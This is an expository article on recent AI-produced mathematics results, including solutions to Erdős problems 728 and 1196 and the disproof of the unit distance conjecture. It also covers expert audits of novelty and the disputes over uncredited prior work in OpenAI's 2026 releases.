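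People therefore settled what had to be proved but did not supply the proof. Some users thought a human observation had also gone into the second proof. Barreto said it had not, and Tao vouched that the result was autonomous.

The theorem is that the gap can be about any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is the gap. The task is then to find an m for which one binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from m + k, divides another, the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Ernst Kummer proved that the exponent of a prime p in the second coefficient's factorization equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. If m is 3, for example, the coefficient is 20, or 2² × 5, and adding 3 to itself takes two carries in base 2 and one in base 5.

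So a suitable m must produce many carries for every small prime, and none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k may be divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. The proof estimates how many values of m between M and 2M fail one of these conditions. When M is large, the failures are too few to fill the range, so at least one value works.

Nobody found an earlier solution to problem 728, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes closely related solutions, published in 1968, to another problem that Erdős had posed. They show that for almost every m, the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides the second binomial coefficient when k is a small enough multiple of log m. The first binomial coefficient is that product divided by k!, so it divides the product and therefore the second coefficient. The 1968 result solves problem 728 for small multiples of log n, and the AI proof extends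 it to every multiple.

The AI proof's method also resembles that of a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance. When forum users asked him about it, Pomerance replied on 11 January that he could get a similar result by modifying his own argument, and he soon wrote a note doing so. This is nearly a control experiment with a human expert, except that Pomerance already knew the result was true. It suggests that the problem had stayed open mainly because no suitable expert was working on it. Within days, AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401 with variations on the same argument. Barreto, who later joined Feng and colleagues as a co-author, stresses in their paper that all three arguments closely follow earlier human ones.

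### Problem 1196

Experts had worked on problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets, such as {4, 6, 9}, in which no number divides another. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the score can barely exceed 1 if all the members are large. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest score of any primitive set, but for sets of large numbers the best upper bound he could prove was about 1.399.

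In April 2026 Liam Price, who knew none of this history, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. Barreto saw that the answer was unusual and alerted experts. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Lichtman said that the raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof.

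The idea is to build a chain of numbers by starting from a large one and dividing repeatedly. Each number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. If the chain is random, the probabilities that it contains each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. To prove the conjecture, it is enough to find a random chain that contains each large number n with a probability of at least 1/(n log n), apart from a correction that vanishes as the numbers grow.

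The key change was the rule for choosing the next number. In much of the earlier work, mathematicians in effect always removed the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. GPT-5.4 Pro's output suggested choosing at random, dividing n by a prime or a power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, the chain goes to 6 with a probability of 28%, to 3 with 28% and to 4 with 44%. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) note in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that the corresponding bound fails by a factor of about 1.78 under the older rule, which helps explain why changing the rule was useful.

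The formula that makes these probabilities add up to 1 is standard in number theory, but nobody had applied it to this kind of question. The result is therefore a transfer, more valuable than the one in problem 728. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thought the problem may have been easier than expected and that the method's long-term significance was still uncertain.

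Alexeev and colleagues, who include Tao, Lichtman and Price, have also used the method to prove another 1966 conjecture (problem 1217) and a revised form of a conjecture that specialists had seen as unifying the area, and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. AI systems helped with several of these results. The paper's claim that earlier authors had overlooked the method since 1935 deserves some weight, because Lichtman had written much of the recent literature and had failed to solve the problem himself. His experience is a better check than a search by someone outside the field.

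### How much neglect explains

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems their agent solved had been open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. That description fits problem 728, but not problem 1196 or the list as a whole. In April 2026 Bloom published his ten favourite open problems, partly to correct people who thought all the Erdős problems were trivial. One was the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved a month later. Bloom writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he had expected AI to make progress on some of the ten eventually, but not so soon.

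A known solution makes a problem look easier, so its difficulty is hard to judge fairly after an AI system has solved it. Bloom avoided this by choosing the problems in advance. In August 2026 he went through the 652 problems then open and picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned them into 68 formal conjectures for testing AI models. Most had received a great deal of attention from mathematicians.

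By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been settled, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Neglect can therefore explain most of the early solutions but not the later ones. The later solutions are still indirect evidence of new ideas, because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed, much as problem 1196 was.

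Solving neglected problems can still matter. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI "is changing how mathematics is done" even by solving easy problems.

### Open questions in Banach space theory

Bloom's site covers only problems that Erdős posed or liked. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, looked for similar questions in Banach space theory, which studies certain infinite-dimensional spaces. Scripts searched the source files of papers for phrases such as "we ask" and "we do not know", and picked 1,433 papers likely to contain real questions. Agents running on OpenAI models then read each passage, checked whether the same paper answered the question later, and tried to settle the remaining questions. They also searched for earlier answers, especially before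 claiming a full solution.

When Acuaviva and Acuaviva counted the results, the agents had recorded 126 full solutions and 102 counterexamples awaiting human review. They had also found 140 questions that another paper explicitly answered, and 116 that an existing theorem answered once the agents restated them. So the literature had already settled 256 questions, slightly more than the 228 the agents claimed to have settled.

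The 116 answers by implication are hard to classify. In each case, no paper mentions the question, but a specialist who knew both the question and the theorem would see the answer at once. Acuaviva and Acuaviva do not count them as new results. An AI laboratory could easily present the same finding as an original proof, because an agent that failed to recognize the theorem might prove it again.

The 228 claims need further checking. People had reviewed 41 other results, verifying 31 and rejecting 10. Because they chose which ones to examine, the rejection rate of about one in four may not apply to the rest. The literature searches were not exhaustive, and a missing reference is easier to overlook than a wrong step in a proof. The number of results counted as new will probably fall as specialists read them.

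Acuaviva and Acuaviva also gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five problems that they or other specialists had chosen for their difficulty. One was whether a known theorem about widely separated points on the unit sphere of any infinite-dimensional space still holds when points that differ only by a complex rotation count as the same. The model's proofs of four were essentially correct. Its proof of the fifth had the right structure, but people had to fill in and reorganize the argument. Specialists had published partial results on several of the five, so neglect is an unlikely reason that the problems were still open.

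### Counting successes on a fixed list

In his July 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". A list drawn up before anyone attempts the problems lets a team report both. When a second DeepMind team ran its agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, it could report that the agent had settled nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Anyone could then examine the nine, and Adamczewski and Bloom found that they belonged to seven problems and fully settled only four. The rest answered part of a problem, a variant, or the problem under one reading of an ambiguous term.

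A maintained list also lets readers measure how often claims of novelty fail, because someone keeps updating the entries after the announcement. In Tao's wiki, the figure is 24 of 81. A laboratory that deletes or quietly corrects a post leaves no comparable record. But as Jiang and colleagues note, the wiki does not count the problems people tried without success, and contributors chose what to enter. The page can also change, so readers cannot reproduce an old count from the published link alone.

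The problems that remain open are becoming a better test. In 2025, a problem's presence on Bloom's list was weak evidence that it was difficult, because perhaps nobody had tried it. Since then, professionals, amateurs and several laboratories have tried one model after another on the list. A problem that is still open is now less likely to have an easy solution, although nobody knows how many attempts have been made on each one. Human effort may be falling at the same time. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". If others also stop, the lack of a human solution will become weaker evidence that humans could not have found one.

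## The unit distance conjecture and its audit by nine mathematicians

Mathematicians had worked on the unit distance problem, number 90 on Bloom's list, since Erdős posed it in 1946. The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed the number could grow only slightly faster than n, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a disproof.

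Before announcing the proof, OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check it. Nine of them wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which appeared with the announcement. The nine were Bloom, Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood, Will Sawin, Daniel Litt, Jacob Tsimerman, Arul Shankar and Victor Wang. They simplified the proof and traced its ideas to earlier work, and each added signed comments.

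### Erdős's grid

Nine points in a row, one unit apart, have eight pairs at distance 1, and a three-by-three grid has 12. A finer grid can do better because some diagonal pairs are also at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains this with a grid whose spacing is 1/5. Each point is one unit from the points five steps away along its row or column, and from those three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Away from the edges, that gives every point 12 neighbours at distance 1 instead of four. With a spacing of 1/√65, each has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

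Finer spacing puts a point's unit-distance neighbours more grid steps away, so points near the edge lose more of them. A 16-by-16 grid has 480 unit-distance pairs at a spacing of 1, 976 at 1/5 and only 912 at 1/√65.

By choosing the best spacing for each size of grid, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, but extremely slowly, because log log n grows so slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is far too weak to prove the conjecture. But most experts believed the conjecture, and Alon and two co-authors had proved that it holds for almost every other way of measuring distance in the plane.

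### How the counterexample works

A grid point can be written as a Gaussian integer, a complex number a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. Moving to a neighbour at distance 1 means adding a number of absolute value 1, called a unit step, such as (3 + 4i)/5. Unit steps come from prime factors. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 splits into 2 + i and its mirror image 2 − i. These have the same absolute value, so dividing the first by the second gives a unit step, (3 + 4i)/5. Each further prime that splits this way, such as 13, adds a choice between two factors and so more unit steps, but it also makes the grid finer.

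The OpenAI model replaced the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of larger number fields, which mathematicians build by adding roots of polynomials to the rational numbers. A number in such a field has several values, depending on which root one picks. For example, 1 + √2 is about 2.414 with the positive square root of 2 and about −0.414 with the negative one. Using all of a number's values as its coordinates turns the field's whole numbers into a lattice, a regular grid in a space of many dimensions. In this proof, each number has f complex coordinates, where f can be arbitrarily large.

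The construction has three steps:

1. Find many unit steps, which are now numbers in a slightly finer lattice whose f coordinates all have absolute value 1.
2. Take all the points of a shifted copy of that lattice whose coordinates lie within some radius R. Adding a unit step moves every coordinate by exactly 1, so if R is large, enough points stay inside this box.
3. Keep only the first coordinate of each point, which is a complex number and therefore a point in the plane. Different lattice points have different first coordinates, and two points that differ by a unit step land exactly one unit apart.

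The exponent stays above 1 because the number of points and the number of neighbours both grow exponentially with f. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the box holds at most 100^f points and that each point has on average 2^f neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 100^0.15, the average point has at least n^0.15 neighbours, so the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^1.15. The new construction keeps the radius fixed and lets f grow, while Erdős's has f = 1 and a growing box.

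Finding enough unit steps is the difficult part. In their version, the nine mathematicians take one ordinary prime p that splits in the larger field into f pairs of mirror-image factors. Using powers of these factors up to k gives (k + 1)^f combinations. But in large fields these factors are usually ideals, which behave like divisors but need not correspond to a number. Ideals fall into classes, and only the ratio of two ideals in the same class is sure to correspond to a number. Dividing that number by its mirror image gives a unit step.

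By the pigeonhole principle, at least one class holds many combinations. If 1,000 combinations fall into 30 classes, for example, some class holds at least 34. Comparing each member of such a class with one fixed member gives as many unit steps as the class has members.

This works only if the number of classes doesn't grow too fast. The field's discriminant, a number that measures the field's complexity, limits the number of classes. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields in which f grows, the discriminant stays below a fixed number raised to the power f, and p always splits completely. Infinite class field towers, which are endless chains of ever larger fields, provide such a sequence.

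Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such chains exist. By their criterion, if the chain's group of symmetries has d generators and at most d²/4 relations between them, the group is infinite and the chain never ends. Forcing a prime to split adds a relation. The nine mathematicians' example uses the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to build the chain and 101 as p. Its group has five generators and at most six relations, which is within the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the chain is infinite.

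These choices give an exponent of about 1 + 6·10⁻³⁸. The excess over 1 is small partly because the nine mathematicians used the smallest power k for which their argument works. By their formula, doubling that power would raise the excess to about 2.5·10⁻²⁰. Sawin (2026) sharpened every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* and reached 1.014. He also showed that this kind of argument cannot go beyond about 1.243 without a better version of its basic counting steps. Within a week, according to the online record *Erdős unit distance exponent*, mathematicians on public forums had posted arguments for exponents up to about 1.036, several of them worked out with ChatGPT.

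The proof is correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal version in Lean that assumes two older theorems about class field towers. The team compared the statements of both theorems with the original sources by hand. A separate formalization of about 33,000 lines, by a system called Aleph Prover, relies on the same two theorems.

### What was old and what was new

The companion paper's abstract attributes crucial ideas in the proof, "at least in retrospect", to three sets of earlier authors, and the body of the paper adds others.

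| Part of the proof | Earlier work | Difference in the new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeonhole argument on classes of ideals | Ellenberg and Venkatesh (2007), following a suggestion by Michel and Soundararajan | They needed one number, and the proof needs exponentially many |
| Endless chains of fields with controlled discriminant | Golod and Shafarevich (1964) | None |
| Making chosen primes split throughout the chain | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna (2021) | The model used a weaker form |
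| Lattices built from such chains | Lenstra (1986) for codes, Litsyn and Tsfasman (1987) for packing spheres | Those problems were already high-dimensional, and this one is in the plane |
| Counting unit steps while f grows, then projecting to the plane | None named | New |

The new step was to let the degree of the field, 2f, go to infinity in a problem about the plane. People had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed field and used infinite sequences of fields in other combinatorial problems, so the result applies known methods to a new setting. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

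The phrase "in retrospect" leaves open how the model came by these ideas. Wang thinks that its chain of thought, the text it produced while reasoning, likely shows that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. But the model used a more complicated type of tower than necessary, because it predicted "nuisances" with the simpler type, and it needed many splitting primes where Sawin later saw that one was enough. This is weak evidence that it was not repeating someone's finished counterexample, which would probably have been tidier.

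Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related ideas in the literature. She told Scientific American that a human who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice". The model's original answer, which OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces word for word, names standard theorems but cites no papers. The version that people edited afterwards credits Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna in a remark but does not include Ellenberg and Venkatesh in its reference list.

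The complaint is partly about fairness, but missing citations also distort judgements of novelty. When a human author gives no source for an idea, readers usually assume the author thought of it independently. That assumption fails for a model, which has been exposed to much of the literature, so someone who read only the model's answer would overestimate how much was new.

### Why people had dismissed the route

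Bloom lists four things that had to come together before a human could have found the proof. A good mathematician had to

1. spend significant time on the unit distance problem,
2. seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often repeated that it was true,
3. believe that it was worth generalizing Erdős's grid to other number fields, and
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems could supply the fields.

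Each condition excludes most of the people who meet the others. Specialists in combinatorial geometry had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, and few of them know class field theory. Several of the number theorists in the group had barely heard of the problem, and Shankar and Wood had never encountered it.

Bloom writes that the model met all four conditions, but OpenAI supplied the first by giving it the problem. The prompt, which an AI system wrote, also made the second easier to meet by presenting a proof and a disproof as equally acceptable answers. The prompt gave no hint about which was right or how to find it. Shankar, who read the chain of thought, reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and went quickly through a wide range of ideas before it reached the crucial one.

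The third condition is harder than it looks, as Sawin explains in the companion paper. Sawin's calculation shows that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid, picking one larger field and letting the box grow, gives Erdős's bound again for every field. Someone who tried several fields in turn would see no improvement, and would have no reason to expect any from an infinite sequence of them.

Tsimerman had begun to try this approach himself. At the suggestion of the mathematician Boris Alexeev, he looked for a counterexample in families of number fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. One has to decide how large the primes and the box should be and how much splitting to demand, and these choices affect one another. He made no progress and stopped. He had not published the attempt,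 so a literature search would not have found it. The general idea was therefore not entirely new to humans, but having it was not enough to find a counterexample.

Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, though she adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. Her estimate is plausible, but it cannot be tested with this group. She also made it after all nine had seen the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it is tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

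If Wood is right, the conjecture's 80-year history is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because mathematicians spent most of that time trying to prove a false statement and few had seriously tried to disprove it before the model did.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998 and runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposes measuring this difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let a suitable expert reconstruct the proof. He measures this length, k, in bits, imagining a book that gives common hints short codes.

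An expert can replace a k-bit hint by trying all 2ᵏ strings of k bits, so a long hint is worth far more than a short one. Gowers therefore suggests a measure like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the expert still needs after receiving the hints. For the unit distance problem he offers three hints: look for a counterexample, generalize the best known construction, and (from Sawin) try number fields of increasing degree with prime ideals of bounded size.

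He does not put numbers on them. The numbers in the following example are invented. The hints count as 1, 4 and 10 bits, and t is in hours.

| Hints given | k | 2ᵏ | t | 2ᵏ + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,001 |
| counterexample | 1 | 2 | 40,000 | 40,002 |
| counterexample, generalize | 5 | 32 | 5,000 | 5,032 |
| all three | 15 | 32,768 | 200 | 32,968 |

The proof's difficulty is the smallest total, 5,032. The third hint saves the expert a great deal of time, but it is so specific that it adds more to the total than it removes.

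Gowers notes that surprising hints should count as more bits. He had thought a little about the problem himself, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. If experts gave a 1 in 32 chance that it was false, the hint to look for a counterexample would count as five bits instead of one. The smallest total would then rise to 512 + 5,000 = 5,512.

The formula adds a number of strings to a number of hours, so the result depends on the unit of time. Nobody has written the hint book, and a different book would give different lengths. The time t depends on the expert and how motivated they are. People write the hints after seeing the proof, when it is easy to pick the useful ones. Gowers acknowledges several such problems, including the time needed to explore partial sets of hints, and says he is "speculating wildly". Sawin doubted that even his own hint would reduce the rest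 of the proof to an exercise.

The measure is still useful for judging what AI systems can reach. If a few short hints are enough, a system that can make thousands of attempts can try every combination. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of the related distinct distances conjecture would need a much longer set of hints because it relied on several surprising ideas. When he first heard the news about the unit distance conjecture, he thought the model had proved it. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it.

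Researchers could make the measure less speculative by using AI models as the experts, because a model can attempt the same problem many times without remembering the answer. In a rough example of this, Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. Repeating this with no hint and with hints of different lengths would show how much each hint helps. The people writing the hints would still know the answer, and the models would have to be older than the announcement and have no web access.

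### Why the nine rated the result so highly

Gowers writes that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Tsimerman says he would accept it for any journal. Alon, who had heard Erdős mention the problem many times in lectures, calls the solution an outstanding achievement and says the model did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

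A proof that uses known ideas can still merit these judgements. Mathematicians often value a proof that connects distant fields, and this one also required a long calculation with no sign along the way that it would work. Bloom is more reserved about what mathematicians can learn from it. He thinks it shows that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than people suspected, but notes that it provides no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

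Litt told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something. When OpenAI later ran the model repeatedly on this problem, it succeeded about half the time at the largest computing budget, according to Understanding AI, so its success was not a fluke. But OpenAI may have been lucky that such a problem was among those it tried. OpenAI (2026) says that it gave the model a collection of Erdős problems, but not how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. Wood similarly notes that readers learn nothing from the result about all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

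### A good audit that is hard to repeat

The companion paper is a good model for checking novelty because its authors include both combinatorialists and number theorists. Alon, Bloom and Gowers could judge what combinatorialists had tried, and the number theorists could recognize the tools and name the papers they came from. Working alone, the combinatorialists could have mistaken standard number theory for invention, and the number theorists might not have known how much effort had gone into the problem. The authors also describe their own failed or abandoned attempts, which records some unpublished knowledge. Because the comments are signed, readers can see that Wood and Alon differ about how hard the problem was.

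Rewriting the proof was part of the check. It separated the essential steps from complications the model had added, so the nine mathematicians could compare the essential steps with earlier work.

The audit still had gaps that only OpenAI could fill. The company chose whom to ask, and Scientific American reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's train of thought. Without a provenance record, they could only point out similar ideas and guess which papers the model had drawn on.

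Other AI results are unlikely to get the same scrutiny. Few problems are famous enough to make nine leading mathematicians set aside other work. This proof also takes only a few pages to explain to a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory, and Wang thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Each of the ten results that OpenAI released at once in August 2026 needed its own mix of specialists.

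## OpenAI's mathematics releases of August and October 2026

OpenAI gave nine mathematicians time to audit the unit distance proof before announcing it. The ten results it announced on 1 August 2026 received much less outside scrutiny. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, saw a draft of one proof the day before the announcement. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had spent years on the problem that another proof addressed, received a write-up a couple of days before the announcement and had not found time to read it. In October the company published 722 manuscripts in one day, so most of the search for prior work had to happen after publication.

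Specialists soon found that several papers failed to credit earlier work, but such a paper can still contain a new result. The two releases include new theorems that rest on uncredited ideas, as well as carefully referenced papers that prove known results.

### Ten problems with "no progress" for a decade

An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, produced the ten results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it wrote a Lean proof of each result.

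Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from the literature without proper citation. This weakens the claim in OpenAI's original announcement that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which would have been good evidence that they were difficult and that the model solved them without recent human help. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent similar sums on without finding a solution, so nobody outside the company knew how many it had attempted.

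### Sphere packing and a 2016 argument

One of the two concerns how much of a space equal balls can fill. In 1,000 dimensions nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians prove upper bounds. The new proof uses a method that Dmitry Gorbachev, Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies developed in the early 2000s. In a repeating packing of balls of diameter 1, the centres are at least 1 apart, and each block of volume V contains N balls. The method uses a function f that is never positive at distances of 1 or more and whose Fourier transform f̂ is never negative.

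Now add up f over the separations between centres. Each ball's separation from itself contributes f(0), and all other pairs contribute zero or less, so the sum is at most N·f(0). Written in terms of f̂, the same sum is at least N²·f̂(0)/V. Therefore

N/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0)

Every suitable f gives an upper bound on how many balls fit, and a smaller ratio gives a better bound. The model found how small the ratio can get in high dimensions. The resulting bound on the filled fraction is multiplied by about 0.658 with each added dimension, and the model proved that no choice of f can do better. Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein's 1978 bound is multiplied by about 0.660. In 1,000 dimensions the new bound is about 40 times smaller, ignoring terms that grow more slowly.

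Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. According to Howlett, OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper, and Miller said this pointed to research misconduct. If Miller is right, the argument was not new and OpenAI should have cited the 2016 paper. The bound is still better than any earlier one, which Miller did not dispute in his complaint.

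It is unclear whether the model took the argument from Miller's paper or worked it out on its own. OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, published with the results, gives a readable history of each proof. For sphere packing, it describes a long first attempt with standard inequalities. To match the final result, the model had to show that a certain radius is at least about 0.318 times the square root of the dimension, but these inequalities gave only 0.282. An AI model wrote this history after reading the original reasoning and the finished papers, so it is a reconstruction and a poor substitute for a provenance record.

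### A group that permutations cannot imitate

The other disputed result is the model's discovery of a group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody could find a group that was not sofic.

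The proof has four main steps:

1. In 2016 Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest studied groups with property (T), a form of rigidity. He proved that any good finite imitation of such a group splits, after negligible changes, into highly connected pieces.
2. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom studied imitations that consist of a single piece. They proved that any group commuting with the rigid group must then look like a finite group on every finite part.
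3. The model found a way to match Kun's separate pieces and extract one to which the 2019 theorem applies.
4. It then built a group in which the commuting part is a copy of Thompson's group V, which does not look like a finite group in this sense. The larger group therefore cannot be sofic.

To find out which parts of the proof mattered, Fournier-Facio rebuilt it with a different group. *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) keeps the model's general criterion, from the third step, and replaces the rest with a construction that uses only what he already knew on 30 July. The resulting group is also non-sofic, and it is torsion-free, meaning that repeating any operation other than doing nothing never leads back to the starting point. Because his replacement was fairly standard, he concluded that the criterion was the key novelty.

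He thinks experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the criterion but might not have thought to state it. The 2019 theorem can be strengthened in countless ways, and many of the resulting statements are false or useless, but an AI system has time to try them. By Gowers's measure of difficulty, the statement of the criterion would be a long hint that left a suitable expert little to do.

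The existence of a non-sofic group was new, and so, as far as specialists could tell, was the criterion. The Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, notes that OpenAI's manuscript credits his 2016 theorem and his joint paper with Thom as the main ingredients of this step. However, a paper from 2019 contradicts the announcement's description of a decade without progress. Howlett mistakenly describes Thom as a co-author of both papers, but Kun wrote the first alone.

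OpenAI removed the sentence on 3 August, according to Fournier-Facio. The page now describes each result as resolving or making substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem", a claim that does not depend on what other people had recently done. Specialists were also still working on related questions, and on 7 August Kun and Thom posted another way to construct non-sofic groups. It builds on both the model's criterion and a theorem by Thom and Vadim Alekseev that had been circulating privately for a month.

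### A specialist looks for the new idea

Yuen's problem concerns games in which two players cannot communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. If they cannot be sure of winning a game, their chance of winning n copies of it played at once should fall as n grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n. The model proved that it falls exponentially. For example, when n is 200, 1/n is 0.005, while 0.9ⁿ is less than one in a billion.

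Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the proof starts where his own paper left off, then overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques he thinks are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other areas. He did not claim to be sure, and asked anyone who recognized the calculations to tell him. This is a reasonable first verdict on novelty a day after publication. The theorem was new to Yuen, the person most likely to know of an earlier proof, but specialists he had not yet found would have to judge whether the techniques were new.

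The paper's presentation makes its new idea harder to compare with earlier work, because readers first have to notice which step is new. Yuen complained that it explains routine material at length and then introduces the crucial step deep in the text "as if this were the obvious thing to do". He had given GPT-5.5 the same problem a month earlier, and it made little progress. This rough comparison suggests that the newer model's training or the way OpenAI ran it made a real difference, but Yuen's attempt was informal and did not have an equal budget.

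### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related problems. An unreleased model had produced most of the manuscripts. The company said it had drawn on advice from an independent group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

Checking the results would take more than 21 person-years, even if three specialists each spent only a week on each family. The writing also makes checking harder. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

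Some of the manuscripts also depend on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether an equation has a rational solution, relies on two other OpenAI papers, and none of these papers had a Lean proof in October. A reader who wants to know what is new in it therefore has to work through several papers in different fields.

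### One AI reading per family

In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University used an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, for a first sorting because so few human readers were available. Xie chose 38 families because their problems were famous. The model read each family separately, using the manuscript, any Lean files and, where OpenAI had released one, a summary of the original reasoning. It usually picked out up to three devices that looked new, such as a lemma or a construction. It then traced each one through the proof, searched the literature for it and its closest relatives, and gave it one of four grades.

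| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New | The search found no precedent, although the parts may be classical | The proof that five colours are too few to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ |
| New combination | The parts are known, but their combination or use appears new | The proof that planar polynomial systems of a given degree have a limited number of isolated closed orbits |
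| Incremental | A variation on a known technique | Fluid flows that can carry out any computation when driven by a suitable force |
| Unclear | The evidence did not support a definite grade | Some of the special-purpose constructions in the disproof of Hadwiger's conjecture on graphs |

The proof about colouring the plane is an example of a result with the top grade. One version of the problem allows any coloured regions, while the other requires regions regular enough to have an area. Mathematicians had long treated the two versions as possibly different. The model proved that, for any number of colours, a colouring of one kind exists exactly when a slightly weakened colouring of the other kind does. The search found no earlier theorem like it.

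Many of the techniques are existing ideas applied to new problems. To prove that Thompson's group F, a relative of V, is not amenable, the model used a 1983 theorem by Yoav Benyamini and Yaki Sternfeld. They constructed a smooth-enough map of an infinite-dimensional ball that moves every point by at least a fixed distance. If F were amenable, an averaging argument would produce a point that the map hardly moves. Xie classifies this as a new use of an old theorem and leans towards calling it new.

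Xie also tested a lemma from a paper on three-layer logical circuits by using it to reach a similar result for circuits with any fixed number of layers. This is some evidence that the lemma is valuable, though it does not show that the lemma was new.

### Missing credit and missing novelty

In the survey's summary table, ten of the 38 families have an "uncited nearest ancestor", meaning closely related earlier work that the paper does not cite. Xie discusses six in more detail.

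| Result | Earlier work the paper omits | Was it in OpenAI's reasoning summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Global solutions for fast-moving plasmas | Cheverry and Ibrahim (2025) | Yes, six times |
| A formula for disordered magnets (spin glasses) | Mourrat and Panchenko; Barbier and Panchenko | Yes |
| How closely fractions can approximate π | Masser (1981); Fischler and Nakamaye (2014) | Xie does not mention it |
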